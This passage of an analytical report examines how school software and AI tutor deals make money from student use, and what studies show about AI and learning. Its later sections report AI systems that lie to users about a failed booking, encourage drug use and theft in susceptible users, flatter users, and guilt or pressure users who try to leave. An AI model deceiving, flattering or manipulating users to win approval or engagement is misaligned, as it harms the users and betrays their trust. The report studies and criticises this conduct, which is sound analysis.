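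The FTC had also proposed adding to the rule its position that schools can authorize data collection only for education. It left this out because the Department of Education was planning changes to a separate student-privacy law, and the two might have conflicted. The FTC said it would keep enforcing its existing guidance, so companies could not assume that Edmodo's conduct had become lawful.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Targeted advertising | Sale of data | Encouraging more use |
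|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPIPA, 2014 | Students using products made for schools | Forbidden | Forbidden | No limit |
| National Data Privacy Agreement, 2020 | Students in districts that sign it | Forbidden | Forbidden | No limit |
| Federal rule, as amended in 2025 | Children under 13 | Only if parents opt in | Only with parents' consent | No limit; the FTC dropped a proposal on notifications |

### Use, loyalty and lock-in

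These rules weaken one incentive for companies to prolong students' use of their products, since a company that cannot show students advertising earns no advertising revenue from an extra hour of use. However, SOPIPA and the standard agreement forbid only targeted advertising. Channel One showed every student the same commercials. An online equivalent would need no student data and might comply with both.

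A ban on outside advertising or the sale of data would have had little effect on Prodigy, which said it did neither. The campaigners instead accused it of unfair and deceptive practices under general consumer law. They objected to how the game persuaded children to want a membership, which a company can do without misusing their data.

In 2024, the FTC proposed requiring companies to get parents' consent before sending children push notifications, the alerts that appear on a device when an app is not open. This was the closest it came to limiting companies' efforts to get children to use their products more. The FTC dropped the proposal from its final rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Finalizes Children's Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection* (2025). The proposal would probably not have covered messages inside a game, such as Prodigy's invitation to return after 4 p.m.

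None of the rules limits companies' efforts to win students' loyalty. A child who gets used to a company's software can become a future customer even if the company never sells data or shows an advertisement. SOPIPA's exemption for general-audience products also leaves a gap when school software leads students to one. YouTube is probably such a product, so the law may not protect a student who moves from an assigned video to the main site.

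The rules do a little more to limit lock-in. A district that can retrieve its records can change providers more easily, though other obstacles to switching remain. The standard agreement also lets a district ask the company to move students' own work into personal accounts. This helps graduates who want to keep old essays, and it may also keep them as customers.

Schools could in principle have negotiated limits on prompts, rewards or upgrades, but they had less leverage than paying customers because they could not threaten to withhold payment for a free product. Any teacher could open a free Edmodo account without a district's signature by accepting terms the company had written.

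## 2023–2026: how AI companies earn money from students' use

An AI company pays for computing every time a student uses its product. Earlier school software cost very little to run for another hour, so a company that gave it away or charged a flat fee could let students use it as much as they liked. An AI company has to consider whether extra use is worth the cost, which depends on who pays and for what. The deals that schools and governments have made since 2023 differ widely on both.

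### Khanmigo and the per-student license

Khan Academy, a nonprofit known for its free online lessons, released an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It designed the tutor to ask questions and give hints instead of answers. Khan Academy's *Services Order for Reach Cyber Charter School* gives the terms it offered an online school in Pennsylvania for 2023–24. The school would pay $60 for each of 400 eighth graders, $72 for each of ten teachers, and another $10 per student for technical support, help setting up accounts, and reports to administrators. The total was $28,720, or about $72 per student.

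Those were discounted first-year prices. At the standard price of $90 per student or teacher, the same order would have cost $40,900. In November 2023, Khan Academy cut Khanmigo's district price from $60 to $35 per student and credited engineering work that had lowered its computing costs, according to THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023). Klemperer's work on switching costs would instead predict a low first price that rises once a school is used to the product.

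The order also limited each person to 40,000 tokens a day (tokens are the words and pieces of words AI companies use to measure text) and the whole school to 553 million a year. If all 410 students and teachers used their full daily allowance, the school would reach its yearly limit in about 34 days. Khan Academy had reason to set a limit because its fee stayed the same however much the students typed, whereas a bottler would not have limited how many drinks a student could buy.

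The order did not stop the school from using another company's tutor as well. But it did tie two products together, because a school could not have the student tutor without the teaching assistant, and every student who used Khanmigo needed a teacher who had it too. Khan Academy may have wanted an adult to supervise each student, but the rule also helped it sell a second product.

Later prices are less useful for estimating what the tutor costs. For 2026–27, Oklahoma districts can buy Khan Academy's district service, with AI tools included, for $2 per student if they belong to a state resource center and $5 otherwise. Khan Academy's *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience* explains that local philanthropists cover most of the cost. In Florida, the School Board of Broward County's *Khan Academy Inc* (2026), an agenda item for a Khan Academy license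 order, records "a positive financial impact of $400,000" for the district, so the district seems to have expected to receive or save money by signing.

### Free access for teachers

Northside, a school district in San Antonio, Texas, adopted ChatGPT for Teachers in August 2026. OpenAI had launched this version of its chatbot in November 2025 and said that American schoolteachers could use it free until June 2027. Garcia (2026), in *Northside ISD joins list of school districts partnering with OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI promised not to mine the data or train other AI models on it.

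If OpenAI keeps to that, it gives up one common way of profiting from a free product. Until the free period ends, every use costs OpenAI money and brings in none. It could gain afterward, because teachers may have built their lessons around ChatGPT by then, and their districts may prefer paying for it to making them start again with something else.

### A custom chatbot for Los Angeles

In 2023 the Los Angeles school board hired AllHere, a small Boston company with little or no experience of AI, to build a chatbot named Ed. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) gives the contract's value as $6.2 million, and Education Week (2024) reported that it covered five years. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho spoke of serving 540,000 students, which would have made the price about $2.30 per student per year.

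Carvalho presented Ed in March 2024 and said that 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately. The next month he told a conference that the chatbot would "fall in love with you." Few students seem to have had the chance to use it. The district later said the trial involved samples of students and parents at a small number of schools, and in July 2024 the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding anyone who had used any part of the system.

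By June 2024, AllHere had run short of money and furloughed most of its staff. LAist reported that the district switched off the chatbot because AllHere's employees could no longer supervise it, and that it stopped payment on a pending invoice. The district had already paid $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $55 for each of the 55,000 students who were supposed to have access. AllHere went bankrupt in September.

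Federal prosecutors then charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and he resigned in June. KLVI's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026) reports that he denied wrongdoing and that prosecutors had not charged him. Carvalho had said that AllHere won the work through legally required bidding and that he had no part in choosing the company.

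The district paid almost half the contract price before many students had used the chatbot, so those payments cannot have depended on how much students used it or learned from it. Other people stood to gain from the sale itself. AllHere's largest creditor, a consultant and friend of Carvalho's, claimed that the company owed her $630,000 in sales fees, which AllHere disputed.

A custom contract can leave the buyer owning the product but still dependent on the supplier. The Los Angeles district said that it still owned Ed, and most of the system other than the chatbot remained available to families. But the chatbot needed people to supervise it, and those people worked for AllHere.

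### National programs

Estonia was the first country to agree to bring ChatGPT to schools nationwide. OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would supply ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, to secondary school students and teachers, starting with the 10th and 11th grades that September. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned "cost-effective pricing" but did not give the price or length of the agreement. By May 2026, the service had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers.

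Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, reports that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to adapt its service for Estonia so that it answers students with questions. A poll had found that more than 90 percent of the country's high school students were already using chatbots for schoolwork, and some people worried that students were letting the chatbots do their assignments. Teachers in the pilot trained on both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The president's stated goal was to use AI "not the most, but the smartest way," according to Ivo Visak, who runs the foundation that helps manage the program. A government with that goal has no reason to reward OpenAI for extra use.

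El Salvador has a larger agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In December 2025 they announced a tutoring system based on xAI's chatbot, Grok, for over a million students in more than 5,000 public schools. Newsday noted that earlier that year xAI had removed Grok posts that appeared to include antisemitic comments. Neither Newsday's report nor Singer's gives the agreement's price or duration, or says whether El Salvador may also use a competitor's tutor.

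In Kazakhstan, a financial services company agreed with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu for 165,000 educators. If that company also pays, the schools have even less to do with the price than a Colorado Springs principal had with the price of Coca-Cola.

OpenAI's aims go beyond any fees it collects. In January 2026 it grouped its agreements in eight countries into a program called Education for Countries. OpenAI (2026) wrote that people were using much less of AI's ability than they could, and that education systems were "a critical route" for closing the gap. Closing the gap would give OpenAI more experienced users, and it would help a country's workers if AI makes them more productive.

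### Which deals are exclusive

None of the published terms forbids a school from using a rival's AI. In that respect, these deals look more like Google's free software than like the soft-drink contracts.

| Deal | Price | Exclusivity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Reach Cyber Charter School, 2023–24 | $60 per student and $72 per teacher, plus $10 per student for district services | None in the order; student tutor tied to the teaching assistant | Khan Academy |
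| Khan Academy with AI tools, Oklahoma, 2026–27 | $2 or $5 per student; donors cover most of the cost | None announced | Khan Academy |
| Ed, Los Angeles, 2023 | $6.2 million, of which the district paid $3 million | Unreported | Keierleber and Moore |
| ChatGPT Edu, Estonia, 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished; teachers also trained on Gemini | OpenAI; Singer |
| Grok, El Salvador, 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Newsday |

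Outsiders can have trouble checking the unpublished terms. In September 2024, The 74, a news organization, asked the Los Angeles school district for AllHere's bid and the district's evaluation of it. Seventeen months later, a district employee wrote to ask whether The 74 still wanted the documents.

A provider can have a privileged position without an exclusivity clause. Miami-Dade's schools introduced Gemini to more than 100,000 high school students. A district that has set up accounts and trained teachers for one chatbot may not want to repeat the work for another. Product design can have a similar effect. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, points out that Khanmigo can see the practice problem a student is working on, because Khan Academy built the tutor into its exercises (*Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*). A student who preferred another company's tutor would have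 to copy each problem into it.

Some governments have deliberately avoided committing to one AI company. Teachers in Iceland's pilot can choose between Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, though students do not use either for now. Singapore's education ministry has been trying tools from several companies, including OpenAI.

### When extra use pays

A short formula helps to show what a company gains from students' use under a per-student license. Its yearly profit from one student is:

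*s* − *c*·*u* + *r*(*u*, *l*)·*V*

Here *s* is the yearly fee, *u* is how much the student uses the product, and *c* is the provider's cost per unit of use. The chance that the school renews is *r*, which may rise with use and with *l*, the amount students learn. A renewal is worth *V* per student to the provider. The formula leaves out costs that don't depend on use, such as building the product.

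The fee is fixed, so extra use pays only if it makes renewal likely enough to cover its cost. Writing Δ for a change, the provider gains when:

Δ*r*·*V* > *c*·Δ*u*

Extra use can make a district more likely to renew, either because students learn more from it or because officials see that students are using what the district bought, and the provider earns the same amount in both cases.

In an invented example, a renewal is worth $60 per student, and the provider gets each student to use its tutor once more a week, or 36 more times in a school year. This raises the chance of renewal by five percentage points, which is worth $3 per student. If a session costs 20 cents, the extra sessions cost $7.20, and the provider loses $4.20 per student. If the cost then falls 13-fold, to about 1.5 cents, the same sessions cost about 55 cents, and the provider gains $2.45 per student. It breaks even at about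 8 cents a session.

AI has recently been getting cheaper at about that rate every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a paper for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average, but the decline slowed from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A school tutor may not need the newest abilities, so the slower rate could be more realistic. Even at that rate, the 36 sessions would cost $1.53 after a year, and the company would make money by encouraging them.

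Roodman and Bye warn that models' test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, so a provider that keeps upgrading may also save nothing.

The example also assumes that a renewal is still worth $60 after costs have fallen. Khan Academy passed on some of its savings when it cut Khanmigo's price, and competition could force other companies to do the same. If the value of a renewal also fell 13-fold, to $4.60, a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of renewal would be worth 23 cents, and the extra sessions would lose money again. Falling AI costs therefore give a provider a stronger reason to encourage use only if they fall faster than the value of a renewal.

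A soft-drink bottler profited from extra sales whether or not the district renewed its contract. If it cleared 10 cents a can after paying the school's commission (another invented figure), 36 extra cans earned it $3.60 that year. The school earned more as well. Under a license, the AI provider spends money on extra use first and recovers it only if that use helps persuade the district to renew, while the school gains nothing from extra use unless students learn from it. The bottler also gained from every additional can, however many students had already bought, whereas an AI provider that is almost sure of renewal has little reason to pay for more sessions.

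The comparison changes if the provider expects to earn money outside the school. Students who get used to a chatbot in class may subscribe to it as adults, so extra use could be profitable even if it had no effect on renewal. This matters most for free products, for which *s* is zero. Khan Academy is a nonprofit and is not trying to maximize profit, but it must cover its costs, and donors who pay for licenses may want to see students using them.

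### What exclusivity changes

A district with only one AI tutor cannot easily tell whether its students would have learned more with another, and it has no replacement ready if it is disappointed. Exclusivity can therefore make renewal depend less on how much students learn. It can also make each renewal worth more to the provider, because the provider keeps all the students and does not have to cut its fee when a competitor's costs fall.

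In another example with invented figures, a provider could improve its lessons for $5 per student. In a district where two tutors compete, the improvement raises the chance of renewal by ten percentage points. A renewal is worth $60, so the improvement brings in an expected $6 and the provider makes it. Under an exclusive contract, a renewal is worth $90, but the improvement raises the chance of it by only four points. The expected gain is then $3.60, less than the improvement costs, so the provider leaves the lessons as they are.

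If officials still check how many students log in, the 36 extra sessions could raise the chance of renewal by five percentage points, as before, but that increase would now be worth $4.50 instead of $3. In this case, exclusivity gives the provider less reason to improve learning and more reason to encourage use.

But exclusivity can also make the provider care less about use. If leaving is so difficult that the district will almost certainly renew, the 36 sessions might raise the chance of renewal by only half a percentage point. That is worth 45 cents, less than the 55 cents the sessions cost even after the 13-fold fall, so the provider would do better not to encourage use. Channel One was in a similar position, because schools had promised it an audience whether or not students liked the news. A long contract can have the same effect in its early years, when renewal is far off. Since idle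 students cost it nothing, an AI company might even welcome low use during that time.

Excluding a rival's chatbot is also harder than excluding a rival's vending machine. Students can open other chatbots on their phones, and most Estonian high school students were apparently using chatbots this way before their schools offered any. A company with the only approved chatbot in a school may therefore still have to compete for students. If contract renewal depends on how much students use the chatbot, that competition could lead the company to improve it or to offer whatever students find easiest.

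### What districts look at when they renew

A district can see how much students use a product more easily than how much they learn from it. Under the Pennsylvania order, administrators received reports on how many students had activated their accounts, how much they used them, and their progress in individual skills. Khan Academy's renewal guide for 2026–27 mentions "usage tracking" among the things a district keeps by renewing. Skill progress is a closer measure of learning, but Khan Academy measures it with its own exercises.

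The timing of renewals also favors usage figures over test results. Khan Academy accepted renewals from most districts between April 1 and July 17, 2026, and from Arizona districts starting February 23. Many states test students in the spring and publish the results in the summer or later, so a district might have to decide before it saw that year's results. Waiting for them was risky because a district that missed the July deadline could lose the link between its class lists and students' accounts.

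Usage figures can also give different impressions of the same product. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year randomized trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, among students who were behind in mathematics. Although 96 percent of them tried the tutor at least once, the median student sent it no messages on two practice days out of three, and wrote to it in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. A district that saw only the first figure would probably think the tutor was a success. Even a count of messages would have exaggerated how much tutoring took place, because most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

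The students did better in mathematics than classmates in the usual remedial sessions, but their gains were about the same as those earlier studies had found for Khan Academy without AI. Khan did not dispute that students had largely ignored the tutor. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in an interview that WSB-TV republished as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

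Khan Academy has since tried to increase use of Khanmigo. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor now appears automatically when a student gets a problem wrong, though it offers little more than a hint to students who ask for help before trying. Students can also earn "gems," a reward in the software, by completing Khanmigo activities. Khan plans to count a problem as correct if a student redoes it with the tutor's help. Schools can turn the tutor off.

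The formula would predict these changes as AI gets cheaper, but Khan Academy did not need a financial motive to make them. Oreopoulos and Low also concluded that the main obstacle was getting students to use the tutor, and a student who has just made a mistake could probably learn the most from it. Khan writes that his staff use data to decide which changes "actually engage students more in learning." The rewards could still produce more of the bare answers and clicks that filled the Tennessee records, and a district that renewed its contract because messages had doubled would not know whether it was paying for those or for engagement in learning.

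School boards do ask about results. Broward County's agenda item refers board members to a summary with a section on measurable outcomes and return on investment. A Texas school board's *Act on agreement with SchoolAI* (2026) concerns another company's classroom AI. Its background note for trustees says that teachers control how students use the product and that the product fits the state's curriculum standards. Both points matter to a school, but neither is evidence that students learn more.

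Evidence that AI tools help students learn is scarce. An article published by the Education Commission of the States (2026) described the question of which AI tools produce learning gains as the most important one, and as still unanswered. States Newsroom's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) found districts struggling to work out which tools were worth the money. Districts had the same difficulty with ordinary software. During the pandemic, the schools of Clark County, Nevada, signed contracts worth at least $70 million with 12 education technology companies and consultants, and Fortune (2023) reported little evidence that such purchases had helped students.

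Some districts do not disclose even usage figures. Los Angeles would not tell The Markup (2024) how Ed had performed or how many people had used it. Stephen Aguilar, a researcher who studies AI in education, told the same outlet that companies should have to "prove out that what they're selling is worth the investment." A district could require such proof by tying part of the fee to students' results.

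Governments get similar figures from national programs. In a May report on Education for Countries, OpenAI (2026) cited as evidence of progress in Kazakhstan that 44,000 active educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about 34 each, and that nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. In Jordan, it counted more than a million students who had used an AI assistant. It reported no test results for students in any country, but it is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study how AI affects learning among 20,000 Estonian students and has promised to publish the findings.

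## 2023–2026: AI trained to hold attention, and what use does for learning

A company's interest in having people use its AI affects the AI's behavior only if someone builds that interest into the AI. Some makers of companion apps and general chatbots have done this, and they or outside researchers have published some of the results.

### Choosing replies that keep users chatting

Chai Research runs an app where millions of people a day chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company set out to make those chats longer and bring users back.

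They started with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot's reply, and noted whether the user had then kept writing. On this data they trained a reward model, a small separate model that scores replies. For each possible reply *r*, it estimates:

*R*(*r*) = the probability that the user keeps chatting, given *r* and the conversation so far

Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest *R*. The chatbot itself stayed the same, although Irvine and colleagues hoped to retrain it on the scores later. The reward model had no information about whether a conversation had done anyone any good. If flattery or suspense made people write back, it would favor replies that used them, without anyone having to instruct the chatbot to do so.

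The team also trained reward models to predict whether a user would press the button that asks for a different reply. It gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose app had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6 percent | +12.1 percent |
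| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6 percent | +24.7 percent |
| Both | +16.8 percent | +30.3 percent |

Retention is the share of users who still used the app on the 30th day, so an increase of 30.3 percent would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 13 percent. Rewarding only longer conversations lengthened them most but did the least for retention, while users were more likely to come back when the app avoided replies they disliked. A company that sells advertising might therefore train its chatbot differently from a company that sells monthly subscriptions, even if both say their goal is engagement.

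Each tenfold increase in the number of examples used to train the method added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Parts of the paper are still in draft, with an X in place of some other figures. An exclusive contract could give a school provider an advantage in data, since the provider would collect every student's conversations, unless the contract barred it from training on them.

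### Training on users' approval

Chatbots can also learn from explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how badly this could go by training a small model on ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

In one test, users asked for a ticket but the booking tool failed. They tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it highly for supporting them. Almost all of the model's answers were safe at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and theft.

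The researchers then had most of the therapy users give sensible ratings and left a minority who rewarded harmful advice. Even when that minority was 2 percent, the model learned to recognize these users and encouraged only them. Training on ratings favors a model that can tell what each user wants, because it gets high ratings from everyone.

Average ratings would not reveal the problem, even though 2 percent of students in a district of 50,000 would be 1,000 children. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behavior only slightly. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

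The experiment made susceptible users easy to spot, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real students might give fewer clues, though an AI tutor with months of recorded conversations would have more information about them. The result is better evidence of what training on approval can produce than of how often it happens.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

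OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, including scores for whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

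Use also seems to have influenced which version OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure by that spring. OpenAI made many versions of the update and chose a handful using intelligence and safety scores. It then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company released it.

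Ratings had affected HH's training, and return visits may have affected the choice of HH, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. After its own investigation, OpenAI blamed the training.

Product features can increase use without any change to the model's training. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is more convenient to return to, and notifications can prompt users to return. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general. Features can also discourage use, such as the reminders to take a break that OpenAI later added to long sessions.

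Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but HH's return figures also rose, and users were not complaining about its usefulness. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which flattered people less, and some users found it cold. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was the fiercest the company had faced. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Staff could have met that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, but the goal also gave them a reason to bring back some of the warmth.

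### Replies to goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. An AI model played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

On five of the six apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss, and in others the character pretended to physically restrain the user. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no such replies.

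De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to what each app is for, since the five earn more when people stay longer. The audit can't establish that this is the cause. Two years earlier, Chai had selected replies to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Some of these apps also offer user-created characters, which may act clingy because their creators wanted melodrama.

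The effect on users is clearer. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral goodbye in return sent an average of 0.23 messages after that, while those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing sent 3.6. Replies that used guilt, pressure or pretended force also kept people longer than a neutral goodbye, but by less.

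Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people kept writing after the manipulative replies. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have counted all of these.

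Such replies may eventually lose a company customers. In another experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A student may find it harder to stop using the only chatbot a school provides, so an exclusive contract could give a company less reason to avoid companion-style features. Some school contracts now forbid these features.

### What Khan Academy tests for

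None of these is a school product. Chai and the other companion apps sell companionship or entertainment, Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and the April 2025 update was for ChatGPT's general audience.

But students use general chatbots for schoolwork, and may later use them for other things. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with school. By March 2025 he was talking with it about suicide, and he died the next month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents have sued OpenAI. One case cannot show whether training on ratings or return visits played any part.

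Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 A/B tests on Khanmigo, its AI tutor for schools, covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* lists the three main measures Khan Academy used to compare versions: how fast Khanmigo replied, whether the student then solved the next problem on the same skill without help, and whether the student was reasoning instead of passively receiving information. Time spent and return visits were not among them. Staff also checked that new versions did not make more mathematical errors or give away more answers.

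Giving Khanmigo a summary of the problems a student had recently got right and wrong raised correct answers on the next problem by 3.4 percent. Pointing out earlier skills the student had not mastered and offering a short review raised correct answers by 2.7 percent. Information about students' past work helped Khanmigo teach, but memory had sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse.

Khan Academy also cut the average wait for a reply by three seconds in one test, because it thinks faster replies keep students focused. Irvine and colleagues had found that an extra second of delay shortened Chai conversations by 3 percent, so a company that wanted only longer chats would have made the same change. Khan Academy checked that the faster version was just as accurate, and it monitored students' reasoning and their answers to the next problem.

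These are the organization's own results, and the score is based on the student's next problem in the same session. A tutor that raises the score may have taught the skill or only prepared the student for one very similar question. Khan Academy adopts a change when it calculates a greater than 95 percent chance that the change helps. At that threshold, about one useless change in 20 would pass by luck.

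To measure reasoning, experts labeled students' chats by hand, refining their criteria until they agreed 85 percent of the time. Staff then used those labels to build an AI judge that scores chats, according to *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, a blog post by the software company GrowthBook. They expect the score to predict learning because students whose chats show more reasoning master more skills on Khan Academy, and students who master more skills do better on outside tests. But diligent students may do all three, so a version of Khanmigo that raises the score might not raise test results.

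### Better practice and worse exams

If using AI reliably led to learning, it would matter less whether a provider tried to increase use or learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this link with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had either a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT or a guarded tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers also gave the guarded tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative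 AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores for students without AI and the estimated effects of each chatbot. The other scores below are calculated from those figures.

| Help during practice | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who worked from books. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both chatbots a success.

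The students also misjudged the effect. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. A provider could therefore have heavy use, excellent practice scores and satisfied users without teaching students anything extra.

When the researchers asked the plain GPT-4 chatbot for answers to the practice problems, it was right only about half the time. But students did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the problems where it made more mistakes. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues concluded that they had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a newer model that rarely makes mistakes would not fix this, and students might rely on it even more.

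Unlike the plain tutor, the guarded one withheld answers and had access to the solutions, so the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered. Students also took the exam right after practice, so the results don't show what they remembered a month later.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, also supports restricting the AI. It concluded that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is not allowed to do the work for them, focuses on strategy and reflection, and has clear safety rules.

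### Giving up sooner

Students who rely on AI might also become less willing to struggle with a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Their participants were paid adults who took part online, so the results may not carry over to schoolchildren.

In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent. Those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. A wrong answer carried no penalty, so skipping brought no advantage, and Liu and colleagues treated it as a sign of giving up.

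The comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was poor at fractions could solve three with the assistant's help, so the group with AI probably kept more weak participants.

A second experiment fixed this by testing 667 people on easy fractions beforehand. The gap narrowed to 71 percent against 77 percent, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7 percent, was not significant. The evidence that brief AI help lowers later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

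Later performance seemed to depend on how people had used the assistant. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone, and skipped 5 percent. The groups had done similarly well on the easy fractions, so it is less likely that only people with weaker skills asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

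### When students ignore the tutor

In ordinary classrooms, many students barely use an AI tutor. Sal Khan compared Khanmigo to a teacher who sits at the back of a class and waits for questions. "Some will; most won't," he told Chalkbeat in an interview that WSB-TV republished. The McGraw Prize, an education award, cites an internal Khan Academy figure that about 15 percent of students with access chose to click on the tutor. In the Tennessee trial, 96 percent tried it, probably because schools there scheduled regular sessions on Khan Academy. The two figures may also count different things.

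*One Click Away* sorted the Tennessee students' messages by type. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24.2 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 12.6 percent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. The remaining 9.3 percent were off topic, including requests for jokes, raps and essays. Bare answers may show little effort, but they are also a natural response to a tutor that asks questions.

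The students' scores still rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the middle of the national range to about the 52nd percentile. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year in the program during its second year raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move that student to about the 56th percentile. Students assigned to the program averaged 30 minutes of practice a week. Since earlier studies had found similar gains without the AI tutor, practice may account for all of the improvement. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* similarly says that the foundation of practice matters more than any single feature, including AI.

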